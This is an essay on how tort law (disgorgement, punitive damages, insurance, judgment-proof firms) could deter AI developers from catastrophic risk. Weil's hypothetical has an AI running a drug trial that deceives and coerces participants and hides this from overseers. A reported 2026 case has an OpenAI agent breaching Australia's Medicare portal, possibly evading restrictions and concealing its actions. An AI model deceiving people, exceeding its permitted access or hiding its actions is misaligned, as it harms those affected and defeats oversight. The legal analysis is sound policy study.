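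None of these calculations requires the court to value the harm, which is a considerable advantage when the harm includes deaths or damage to public institutions. But the probability of an AI catastrophe may be just as hard to estimate. Suppose the court assumes a 1% chance when the developer correctly believes it is 0.5%. The court would set damages at $200 billion, and the developer would expect to pay $1 billion and still gain $1 billion by leaving out the safeguard. With damages of $1 trillion, the developer would expect to pay $5 billion, and the court would not need to know the probability. This comparison assumes that the developer could pay either award.

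Adding up past savings avoids the need to estimate a probability, but it works poorly for very rare events. If a developer made 20 unsafe releases in its lifetime, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would be about an 82% chance of no catastrophe and no payment. Even if one occurred, the developer would return only what it had saved so far. The method makes more sense for a trucking company that has an accident every few months.

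### More activity by injurers, less by victims

The size of the award affects more than the level of care. In Shavell's example of an accident that causes a loss of 100, moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. Under strict liability, the award must therefore be at least 60 (3 divided by 0.05) to make moderate care worthwhile.

Here are the average costs each time the injurer carries on the activity under strict liability:

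| | Award of 100 (compensation) | Award of 60 (disgorgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Injurer's total cost with no care | 15 | 9 |
| Injurer's total cost with moderate care | 13 | 9 |
| Victims' unpaid loss when injurer takes moderate care | 0 | 4 |

An injurer who values the activity at 11 would stop if it had to pay full compensation but would continue under the smaller award. Society would then lose, because the activity costs 13 in care and accidents. Cooter and Porat therefore expect their measure to increase injurers' activity in most cases. They expect victims to be less active, since people who bear part of the loss have a reason to avoid the danger or protect themselves.

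In the 2014 draft, Cooter and Porat count extra activity as an advantage when it benefits outsiders. If the activity in the example also brought a benefit of 5 to people who paid nothing for it, its total value would be 16, and full compensation would have stopped a worthwhile activity. Some AI models may well produce such benefits, such as medical discoveries that other companies can use. But extra releases would also add danger that care does not remove.

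Under negligence, the difference is much smaller because a developer that takes due care owes nothing under either measure. The size of the award still matters if developers are unsure what courts will require. A developer that feared paying for $1 trillion of harm after an honest misjudgment might delay a useful model for far too long. A smaller award would reduce that fear, which Cooter and Porat claim as another advantage of their proposal. However, the victims of a careless developer would receive less than they lost.

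### The problem of breaking even

An award of exactly *B*/*p* only makes carelessness as profitable as care. Huang objects that lawyers often describe disgorgement as a severe deterrent, when exact disgorgement leaves the wrongdoer in "equipoise" between acting and not acting. Cooter's small addition to the award is one way to make carelessness less profitable than care.

Huang notes that other losses, such as legal fees and customers' trust, often discourage the wrongdoer in practice. Courts can also take more than the true gain. Some ignore what the wrongdoer could have earned by doing something else, and the Restatement allows courts to deny conscious wrongdoers deductions that innocent ones would receive. Such an award is partly a penalty, even if the court calls it disgorgement.

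Huang considers this form of deterrence fragile because the wrongdoer may also gain benefits that a court cannot take away. He discusses Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst who published a memoir about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency for review. The U.S. Supreme Court made Snepp give up his profits, but it could not take away any satisfaction he got from informing the public. A developer's managers might likewise value being the first to release a new kind of model, even if a court later took all the money the model earned. Adding a fixed sum to the award would deter them only if the sum exceeded the value of whatever benefits the court had left them.

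### Mixing disgorgement with another remedy

Exact disgorgement is a weak deterrent by itself because it leaves wrongdoers at break-even. For the same reason, a court can mix it with compensatory damages, or any other remedy, without changing wrongdoers' choices.

Suppose an act brings a gain of *g*, the other remedy costs *r*, and *p* is now the chance that the court orders that remedy instead of disgorgement. The wrongdoer's expected profit is:

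*p*(*g* − *r*)

Since *p* is positive, this has the same sign as *g* − *r*, so the wrongdoer makes the same choice as it would under the other remedy alone.

Huang uses the example of a chemical company that must decide whether to replace a leaking rail car. Suppose keeping the car would save the company $30,000 but cause a spill that costs other people $90,000. If compensatory damages were certain, the company would lose $60,000. If there were a two-thirds chance of damages and a one-third chance of disgorgement, it would expect to lose $40,000. With a one-fifth chance of damages and a four-fifths chance of disgorgement, it would expect to lose $12,000. It should replace the car in all three cases. If the spill cost others only $21,000, it should keep the car in all three.

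The other remedy could be a civil penalty instead of compensation. The mixture would still deter completely if the penalty were larger than the gain, but not if it were smaller. Suppose the developer that gained $2 billion faced equal chances of disgorgement and a $1 million penalty, the maximum for one violation of the California act. It would expect to keep about $1 billion, so it would leave out the safeguard.

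Ordering disgorgement more often does not necessarily deter more people, which may disappoint its supporters. A court could also order it in many cases without discouraging useful acts, so those who prefer compensatory damages have less reason to fear it than they might think.

### Conditions for the mixture to work

The result holds only if the wrongdoer thinks it might face compensatory damages instead of disgorgement. The chance can be small, and the wrongdoer can misjudge it, because the calculation has the same sign for any positive probability *p*. But the result doesn't apply to a company that knows its case will end in disgorgement.

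If the wrongdoer does not know how much harm it will cause, the cases in which courts award compensation must also reflect the average harm across all cases. Suppose a company can gain $3 million from an act that is equally likely to cause $1 million or $9 million of harm. The average harm is $5 million, which exceeds the gain, so the law should deter the act. Now suppose courts award compensation for the smaller harm but switch to disgorgement for the larger one because it is too hard to measure. The company would come out $2 million ahead half the time and break even otherwise, so it would go ahead.

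This would be a serious danger with AI, because the largest disasters would probably also be the hardest to value. If courts ordered disgorgement whenever valuation was too difficult, developers would leave the losses that matter most out of their calculations. Huang advises courts not to link the choice of disgorgement to the size of the harm, but he admits that they may struggle to convince future wrongdoers that no link exists.

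Disgorgement must also take the exact net gain and leave the wrongdoer with no other costs or benefits. Suppose the chance of compensation is one-third, the chance of disgorgement is two-thirds, and disgorgement always takes $100,000 too much. The wrongdoer will then act only if its gain exceeds the harm by more than $200,000. Huang shows that the required excess is *x*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *x* is the amount by which disgorgement is too high and *p* is the chance of compensation, so the error matters more when courts use disgorgement more often.

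Legal costs can distort the decision even if both remedies are exact. If the wrongdoer would spend $100,000 on lawyers in any case, certain compensation would deter it from acts whose gain exceeded the harm by less than $100,000. With a one-third chance of compensation and a two-thirds chance of disgorgement, that margin would rise to $300,000, because mixing the remedies shrinks the expected profit or loss from the act but not the legal bill. Huang suggests deducting the legal costs from the disgorgement award, which would bring the margin back to $100,000.

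His basic model assumes that the act always causes harm and always leads to liability. For a risky act, the court must either count what the defendant saved on the occasions when no harm occurred or multiply the award, so the mixture has the same difficulties as Cooter and Porat's formula.

### When the harm is hard to measure

Huang suggests that a court could take the gain in some cases where it cannot measure the harm, and keep awarding compensation where it can. The gain and the harm need not be close in value, because taking the gain is meant only to cancel the wrongdoer's profit.

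Huang thinks this would suit regulators better than private lawsuits, since regulators have less need to match the payment to a particular victim's loss. He imagines a spinach producer that skips bacterial inspections for a year and makes 100 people seriously ill. Only ten sue, and they settle privately. The US Food and Drug Administration could fine the company 90% of what it saved, since the settlements would cover a tenth of the harm.

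Suppose the company saved $5 million and caused $20 million of harm. It would pay $2 million to the ten victims who sued and a fine of $4.5 million, for a net loss of $1.5 million. If the harm were only $3 million, it would pay the ten $300,000 and the same fine, and keep $200,000. In both cases the company's profit or loss is a tenth of what it would have been with full compensation, so the regulator gives it the right incentive without measuring the other 90 victims' harm. This works only if the ten who sued suffered about as much on average as those who did not.

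The mixture can also correct for wrongs that go unnoticed. Suppose someone traces an outbreak to its source only a third of the time, and the company then compensates all 100 victims. In those cases, the regulator could also fine the company twice its savings. On average, the company would pay two thirds of its savings and one third of the harm. It would therefore profit only if its savings exceeded the harm, just as it would if it always paid full compensation.

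Huang would also let regulators use disgorgement when an outcome is a fluke. In his example, an oil company neglects several safety checks and loses control of a well, but unusual seismic conditions seal the well before much oil escapes. A fine based on the tiny spill might lead other companies to think the neglect was cheap, so the regulator could instead take what the company saved by missing the checks. An AI regulator could treat a near miss the same way.

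But Huang would omit unusually bad outcomes as well as unusually good ones, which would be a mistake for AI. If a regulator excluded the catastrophe in the hypothetical release as an outlier, the developer would weigh its $2 billion saving against only $10 million of expected harm.

### When the victim can choose

The law sometimes lets victims claim either their loss or the wrongdoer's gain, for instance after a copyright violation or a conscious wrong. Victims will usually choose the larger sum, so the wrongdoer breaks even when its gain is larger than the loss and loses money when the loss is larger. Huang points out that the deterrence then comes from compensatory damages, because disgorgement only removes the profit. As long as the wrongdoer sees some chance that the harm will exceed its gain, it expects to lose money on average and will not act.

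Letting plaintiffs choose between disgorgement and compensation is useful if the law is meant to forbid an act, but it would deter worthwhile acts if the law is only meant to charge for them. Huang suggests allowing the choice only against wrongdoers with bad intent, or letting only public enforcers seek disgorgement. For example, a court could offer the choice when a developer knew that a safeguard was necessary and left it out to save money, but award only compensation after an accidental lapse.

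Even an award equal to the developer's gain may be too small if liability depends on a rare accident. In the hypothetical near miss, victims could claim the developer's $2 billion gain instead of their own $100 million loss. But a 10% chance of paying $2 billion is an expected cost of $200 million, a tenth of what the developer saved. If the near miss were the only accident that could make the developer liable, the award would have to be $20 billion under Cooter and Porat's formula.

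## The case for damages above the harm proved in court

Cooter and Porat divide the injurer's gain by the probability of liability. Economists who want to keep harm as the measure divide the harm by that probability instead, which produces a larger award whenever the harm exceeds the gain. After the near miss in the hypothetical release, an award of $20 billion would cancel the developer's gain, but charging the developer for the danger it created would require about $100 billion.

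### Multiplying for harm that goes unpunished

An injurer may escape liability because nobody traces the harm to it, or because the victims never sue. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that deterrence ordinarily justifies an award above the harm only when the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If victims recover damages one time in four, the award should be four times the harm, so that on average the injurer pays for all of it.

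Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, gives a similar example. A firm runs a 1% risk of leaking toxic waste and causing $6 million of damage. It could alter its plant so that a leak would be just as likely but would cause only $5 million. The alteration would lower the expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so it is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. But a firm with a one-in-four chance of paying after a leak would save only $2,500 in expected liability, so it would refuse to spend $5,000 on the alteration. Multiplying the damages by four would raise the firm's saving to the full $10,000.

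Craswell thinks the law almost never needs this multiplier. Courts are usually more likely to punish worse conduct, so a firm that improves its conduct both lowers the damages it would owe and raises its chance of paying nothing. Suppose altering the plant also cut the chance of liability from 25% to 20%. Multiplying damages by four would then save the firm $20,000, twice what society gains from the alteration. The firm would spend too much on safety, and the right multiplier would be two.

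The size of the award matters even less under a negligence rule that courts apply without mistakes. Any award above $20 billion after the near miss would be enough to make the developer add the safeguard, and an award of $100 billion would have no further effect. The larger award matters if courts make mistakes in judging care, or if developers are strictly liable.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

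If a developer that caused a catastrophe escaped liability, it would probably be because it could not pay or because no court was left to make it pay, rather than because it went unnoticed. Multiplying the damages is useless in either case, since a $4 trillion judgment is no easier to collect than a $1 trillion one.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed adding punitive damages when a smaller harm reaches court and the way it happened suggests that the same system could have caused a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the expected cost of that catastrophe while it still had money and the courts still worked.

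Weil calls a risk "uninsurable" if the harm would be too large to compensate in practice. Human extinction is the extreme case, but an accident that killed a million people would also qualify, because the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that the largest existing policies cover around $10 billion, although his paper had used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and let companies raise it by showing that they could insure more. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe compensatory damages for harms up to that size, and punitive damages for the risk of anything larger.

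The main example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and conceals this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The company presumably believed that the system would do what it was told, or it would not have deployed it, but it could not have been sure that any failure would be so limited.

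Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. That is an enormous windfall, and Weil has suggested that some of the money could go to someone else. This would not change the company's incentive, because the company would pay the same amount.

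### Weil's formula

Weil sets out the calculation for each plaintiff in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *S* is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct.
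- *EP* is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, and *EA* is the average elasticity for all compensable injuries.

The elasticity measures how much preventing the small harm would also prevent the large one. It would be 1 if precautions that halved the plaintiff's expected injury also halved the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if those precautions reduced the catastrophic risk by only 10%.

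Suppose the system's deception caused half of the $10 million of harm in the clinical trial, with an elasticity of 1, and a mistake in calculating doses caused the other half, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. The people the system deceived would share about $1.67 billion, and those who got the wrong dose would share about $330 million.

However, the elasticities divide the $2 billion among the plaintiffs without reducing it. If the dosing mistake had caused all the injuries, *EP* and *EA* would both be 0.2 and the company would still owe the full $2 billion, even though the accident had little connection to the catastrophe. A court would therefore have to decide first whether the two dangers were related closely enough to justify any punitive damages. Weil's description of the proposal assumes that the court would make this decision, but the formula does not include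 a test for it.

### A $100 billion award for a $100 million harm

In the hypothetical release, *N* is $10 billion, the expected harm from a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The near miss has a 10% chance of happening and would cost its victims $100 million, so the expected compensable harm at the time of release is $10 million. If it happens, the victims lose ten times that amount, and under the formula they receive ten times *N*, or $100 billion. The developer has a 10% chance of owing this amount, so its expected cost is $10 billion, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

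Weil omits this last step in his own example. He divides the punitive damages by the harm the system actually did, and in explaining the formula he also treats *CT* as the sum of actual harm. Calculated that way, the award after the near miss would be $10 billion, and the developer's expected payment would be $1 billion. Even if a court also seized all the developer's $50 billion after a catastrophe, the total expected payment would be only about $1.5 billion, so leaving out the safeguard would still be profitable.

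The smaller award works only if a compensable accident is almost certain. Weil wants companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, which here requires an award of $100 billion, even though that is twice what a court could collect.

### Malice, recklessness and the Constitution

American law normally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil compares to gross negligence. A developer whose managers knew about the danger and left out the safeguard to earn another $2 billion might well meet that test. The company in the clinical trial example probably would not, because it thought its system was safe.

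Weil replies that punitive damages exist because compensation alone would deter too little, which can be true even when no one acted maliciously. Polinsky and Shavell also see a tension between deterrence and the law's emphasis on how reprehensible the defendant was. They doubt that punitive damages do much to punish a corporation, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees responsible. But many people, including judges, see punitive damages as expressing society's disapproval, and it seems odd to disapprove of a company that took every reasonable precaution.

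State courts could drop the requirement, but Weil does not expect them to, noting that they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell, who are more prestigious than he is. A July 2026 study of 559 federal opinions, described in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, found that courts have mostly handled AI with existing law. Legislatures could change the rule by statute, but Weil concedes that their tort reforms almost always limit liability. He hopes politicians seriously considering a ban on some AI models would find his proposal moderate by comparison.

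Weil still proposes punitive damages, although *The case for AI liability* (2025) argues for strict liability without mentioning them. They were among the proposals in a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised for February 2026. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues against strict enterprise liability on the grounds that it would duplicate insurance coverage and could cost the people it is meant to protect more than the added safety is worth.

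Even if a state abolished the malice requirement, the U.S. Constitution would still limit the award. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered that his new BMW had been repainted before he bought it. A jury valued his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, the amount he had requested because BMW had sold about 1,000 such cars. This was close to the multiplier principle, since few of the other buyers were likely to sue. Alabama's supreme court reduced the punitive award to $2 million, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that even this was grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the civil penalties for comparable misconduct.

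Weil's proposal requires an award of 1,000 times the compensation for the near miss, but the guideline in *State Farm* would normally keep punitive damages below ten times the compensation, or $1 billion. The developer would then expect to pay at most about $110 million in total for a near miss, compared with its gain of $2 billion.

The Court was even stricter about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. According to FindLaw, the jury awarded some of the plaintiffs $287 million in compensation and imposed $5 billion in punitive damages on Exxon, which an appeals court reduced to $2.5 billion. In 2008 the Supreme Court limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of the compensation, relying on the median ratio in samples of past verdicts. Hersch and Viscusi argue in *Punitive Damages by Numbers* that this median gives no sound scientific basis for an upper limit. The economic argument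 for a very high ratio applies to unusual cases, which a median does not describe.

Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to approve high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages but says that some precedents support them. One is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because TXO's scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had succeeded. By that standard, $100 billion looks modest beside a potential loss of $1 trillion. But TXO was deliberately trying to cause the larger loss, and the same victim would have suffered it. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. After that decision, it would be hard to defend an award based on the deaths such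 people would have suffered in a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests that a statute warning companies in advance might ease the Court's concerns about fair notice, but it would not resolve the objection to punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

### What a jury would have to estimate

A jury would have to estimate *N* as a reasonable person would have when the company released the model. Weil suggests starting with tests of particular routes to disaster. One set of tests would be used to estimate the chance that the model is capable of following a route, and another to estimate the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 20% and 5%, the combined chance would be 1%. Adding up the expected harm from the tested routes would give a minimum for *N*, because the tests might have missed others.

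The numbers become much harder to judge as the possible harm grows. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so at that rate they would value eight billion deaths at $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then add $80 billion to *N*, eight times the figure in the invented release. Jurors would have to decide whether the chance was one in a million or one in ten million, and no model has a track record that could help them.

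Ordinary damages law could also produce an absurdly low figure. Weil explains that almost no state compensates for the value of a life to the person who lost it. Relatives can sue for what they lost, and the estate can sue for suffering and expenses before death. If courts applied these rules literally, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. Weil does not expect courts to do so, but he would like legislatures to include the value of the victim's life in wrongful death damages.

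There is experimental evidence that jurors struggle with much simpler calculations. In Viscusi's *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, 353 people eligible for jury service tried to apply punitive damages formulas to a series of cases. Few reached the correct amount. Many abandoned the formula when they learned what the plaintiff's lawyer had asked for or what the media had reported about similar awards, and chose a figure close to that number.

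Weil thinks juries don't need to be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. But a lawyer's demand pushes jurors in one direction, and errors about very small probabilities may not average out. If half of juries put a 1% risk at 0.1% and the other half put it at 10%, the awards after the near miss would be $10 billion and $1 trillion. Their average is about five times the correct amount.

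He also argues that regulators need to estimate the same risks, and that a jury has better information because it has seen how the system failed. This is a good reply to anyone who would leave the problem to a regulator. But a regulator deciding whether to require the safeguard would only have to judge whether the chance of catastrophe was above the break-even point of about 1 in 500, whereas the jury would have to choose a specific probability and multiply it by $1 trillion.

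The economist Robin Hanson has proposed limiting the jury's discretion with a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. A fixed formula would increase punitive damages for each item that applied to the case. Weil considers the formula arbitrary, because it gives every item the same weight and many items are matters of degree. He would welcome a better formula that legislators could write into a statute, but he doesn't think anyone knows enough to design one yet.

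Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to vary so much that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He would instead charge developers a fee for each training run, based on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, respondents who expect most others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly too. Developers would still have a motive to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Weil objects to taxing models in advance because nobody can yet assess how risky a system is before it has done any harm. Trout's survey would only partly answer this objection, because it can collect only what the experts already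 know.

### Removing the warning and leaving the danger

A developer that fears a huge award after a near miss could try to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a cheap filter cut the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1% but left the chance of catastrophe at 1%. If the award stayed at $100 billion, the filter would reduce the developer's expected punitive damages from $10 billion to $1 billion, and releasing the model without the real safeguard would be profitable again.

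Weil's formula can account for this if the court uses the harm expected at release. With the filter, that harm falls from $10 million to $1 million, so the award for a near miss rises to $1 trillion and the expected punitive damages remain $10 billion. But a court could collect only $50 billion of that award, so the developer's expected payment would fall to $500 million. If the filter prevented near misses altogether, the expected payment would be zero even if a court could collect any award in full.

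Weil accepts that his proposal fails if developers can be confident that no smaller accident will precede a catastrophe, but he sees no strong reason for such confidence. He expects some dangerous systems to reveal themselves earlier, either because they have narrow or short-term goals that give them no reason to avoid detection, or because they try to gain power and fail. One such accident might be enough for the proposal to work. In principle none is needed, since a developer that expects punitive damages may make its system safer to avoid them. Where smaller accidents are unlikely, he would rely on other policies.

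A developer might also hide a near miss. In theory, Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier could correct for that by doubling the award if only half of near misses were discovered, but the larger award would give the developer even more reason to hide the next one. California's penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report a safety incident is trivial compared with a $100 billion award.

### The Australian Medicare breach

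In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Compensatory damages for these effects would presumably be small. Under Weil's proposal, a court would also have to consider what else the agent might have done.

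The reason for the breach would matter most. An agent that deliberately evaded a restriction might do the same in a more dangerous setting, whereas one that got in through an unprotected page might show only that the portal was badly secured. The court would need the agent's instructions, a record of its actions, and evidence of whether it tried to conceal them. To estimate *N*, the court would also need the results of OpenAI's pre-release tests, since Weil would judge the company by what it knew or should have known at that time.

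It would then have to consider what could have prevented the breach. Blocking the agent from government websites might have been enough, but would do little to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Training the agent to respect limits everywhere might reduce both dangers, which would justify a much larger award. Experts could easily disagree about which measure fits the case, and the choice might change the award by billions of dollars.

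An Australian court would not have to apply the U.S. Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages, but it might have trouble collecting a large award from an American company. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's tort judgments, though he admits it may not be feasible.

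## Developers that could not pay for a catastrophe

Even a court that could enforce its judgments in every country could collect only what the developer owned. In the hypothetical release, the catastrophe costs other people $1 trillion and the developer has $50 billion, so $950 billion of the harm would go uncompensated. The developer would lose the same $50 billion whether the court ordered $1 trillion in compensation or the $200 billion that Cooter and Porat's formula gives.

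In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how this limit changes behavior before an accident. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like a liability of $30,000, since either would take everything. Companies have the same incentive. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with only $100 million in assets decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

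### Care and activity when assets are limited

In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the loss an accident would cause. Care lowers the probability, but each additional dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best level of care minimizes the total cost to society:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

An injurer whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. If it is risk-neutral and strictly liable, it minimizes a different sum:

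*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

Spending another $1 million on safety is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,000,000. A developer with $50 billion would benefit from spending the $1 million only if it lowered the chance by more than 1 in 50,000, a reduction 20 times as large.

The injurer therefore takes too little care, and the shortfall grows as its assets shrink. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all. It also engages in the risky activity too often, because it goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, even if the full cost to society is greater.

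Shavell's table of care levels shows both effects for an accident that causes a loss of 100. Under strict liability, an injurer with assets of 40 expects to lose 6 if it takes no care (a 15% chance of losing 40) and 7 if it takes moderate care (3 for the care plus a 10% chance of losing 40), so it takes none. It will also carry on an activity worth only 8 to it, although the accidents cost society 15 on average.

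A negligence rule gives the same injurer a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. If the law required moderate care, the injurer could spend 3 and owe nothing, while carelessness would still cost it 6. Moderate care is the less expensive choice for any injurer with assets above 20 under negligence, compared with 60 under strict liability, and these thresholds are the same as those for the size of an award. But under negligence, injurers still engage in too much of the activity.

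### The assets needed to deter the hypothetical release

If the developer leaves out the safeguard, it has a 1% chance of losing its $50 billion, an expected loss of $0.5 billion. Compensation for the near miss adds only $10 million. The developer gains $2 billion from the omission, so its expected net gain is about $1.5 billion.

Compensatory damages would deter the omission only if 1% of the developer's assets exceeded $2 billion, which means assets of more than $200 billion. Cooter and Porat's award is also $200 billion, because under either remedy a careless developer must stand to lose at least its gain divided by the probability of paying. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.5%, leaving out the safeguard would still do more expected harm than good, but the developer would need $400 billion in assets for the threat of damages to deter it.

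A negligence rule would lower the threshold if some danger remained after the developer had taken proper care. Suppose the chance of catastrophe was 0.5% with the safeguard and 1.5% without it. Under strict liability, adding the safeguard would reduce the developer's expected loss by 1% of its assets, so the threshold would still be $200 billion. Under negligence, a developer with the safeguard would not be liable, so adding it would reduce the expected loss by 1.5% of assets and the threshold would fall to about $133 billion. That is still too high to deter a developer worth $50 billion. Such a developer could easily pay a demand for the $2 billion gain, provided the demand could be made before a catastrophe.

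The developer could in theory buy insurance for the rest of the harm, but it has little reason to. If a person with $30,000 in assets bought insurance against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses that the victims would otherwise bear. At a fair price, full insurance for the careless release would cost the developer $10 billion, while its expected loss without insurance is $0.5 billion. Shavell finds that risk-neutral injurers in this position buy no insurance, and that risk-averse injurers buy it only if their assets are large enough relative to the harm.

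### Evidence from oil wells and factories

Texas offers a good test of the theory because it raised the amount that oil and gas drillers stood to lose. A 2001 law required drillers to post bonds, which are financial guarantees that help pay for cleanup if the driller doesn't do it. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied what happened as the rule took effect between March 2002 and February 2003. Each driller had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, in a month assigned by the state regulator. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of drillers that had posted bonds with that of drillers that did not yet need to, in the same month and at the same oil price.

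The rule increased the share of drillers leaving the industry by 5 to 7 percentage points. About 28% of the smallest fifth of drillers left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The smallest four-fifths also cut their output by about 5%.

The environmental results were larger. Drillers leaving the industry had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month in total, and this fell to about three. The rate of water protection violations fell by about 24%, and blowouts per active rig fell by 69%. The blowout figure is the least certain, because Boomhower had only statewide data on blowouts. Comparing Texas with Louisiana, which made no such change to its law, reduced the estimated fall to 51%, with a wide margin of error.

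These findings fit Shavell's predictions about both care and activity. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that insurers based their prices partly on a driller's safety record, and many of the drillers with the worst records left. Production then moved to larger companies that were more likely to follow the rules.

The bonds were also far smaller than the potential harm. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reported that a company with 100 wells posts $250,000, or $2,500 a well, while plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000. A bond worth about a tenth of the cleanup cost can evidently improve behavior, but it doesn't cover most of the cleanup. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 wells whose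 operators had gone out of business without plugging them.

A company can also reduce what it stands to lose by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up pollution left by an insolvent subsidiary. Some federal appeals courts had previously made parents pay if they controlled, or could control, the subsidiary, while others already followed a narrower rule. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment, with data on the plants of 6,953 parent companies.

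In regions where parent companies gained protection, plants increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% over the next five years, relative to plants elsewhere with the same parent or the same chemicals. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment barely changed, so Akey and Appel attribute the extra pollution to less care rather than more activity. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay, as Shavell's model would predict. But the increase was modest, which suggests that most plants had other reasons to limit pollution.

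The evidence that whole industries reorganize to avoid liability is more mixed. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that can take many years to cause disease, which gives a company time to move its assets out of reach. They linked changes that courts and legislatures made to US liability rules between 1967 and 1980 to the entry of small corporations into risky sectors, as one would expect if large companies were handing over their most hazardous tasks. A later analysis of state pollution laws, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown. Strict liability still made toxic releases less frequent and less severe overall.

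Owners can also sell a liability along with the asset that creates it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four US states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tended to pass to smaller companies. Five years after a transfer, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that stayed with their owners, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). An AI developer could similarly license a risky model to a company with few assets and leave that company to deploy it.

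### Whether leading AI developers could pay

Four-fifths of Texas drillers had revenues below about $1 million a year, whereas the leading AI developers take in billions. But a company's ability to pay depends on the size of its assets relative to the harm, and large companies go bankrupt too. Akey and Appel mention pollution claims by the US Environmental Protection Agency of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims.

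Trout (2025) asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* whether AI developers could pay an unexpected liability of about $20 billion. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, chose that sum because it is roughly the most that any company's combined insurance policies cover. It is not an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost, and it is a fiftieth of the loss in the hypothetical release.

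Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed the test easily, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout thought many of the startups would fail it. Their main assets were algorithms, brands and skilled employees, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. The employees could also leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors, but only if the disaster had not scared them away.

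Trout regarded xAI as safer than most startups, partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it. That seems too generous, because shareholders can normally lose only what they have invested. Musk could have let the company fail and kept the rest of his fortune.

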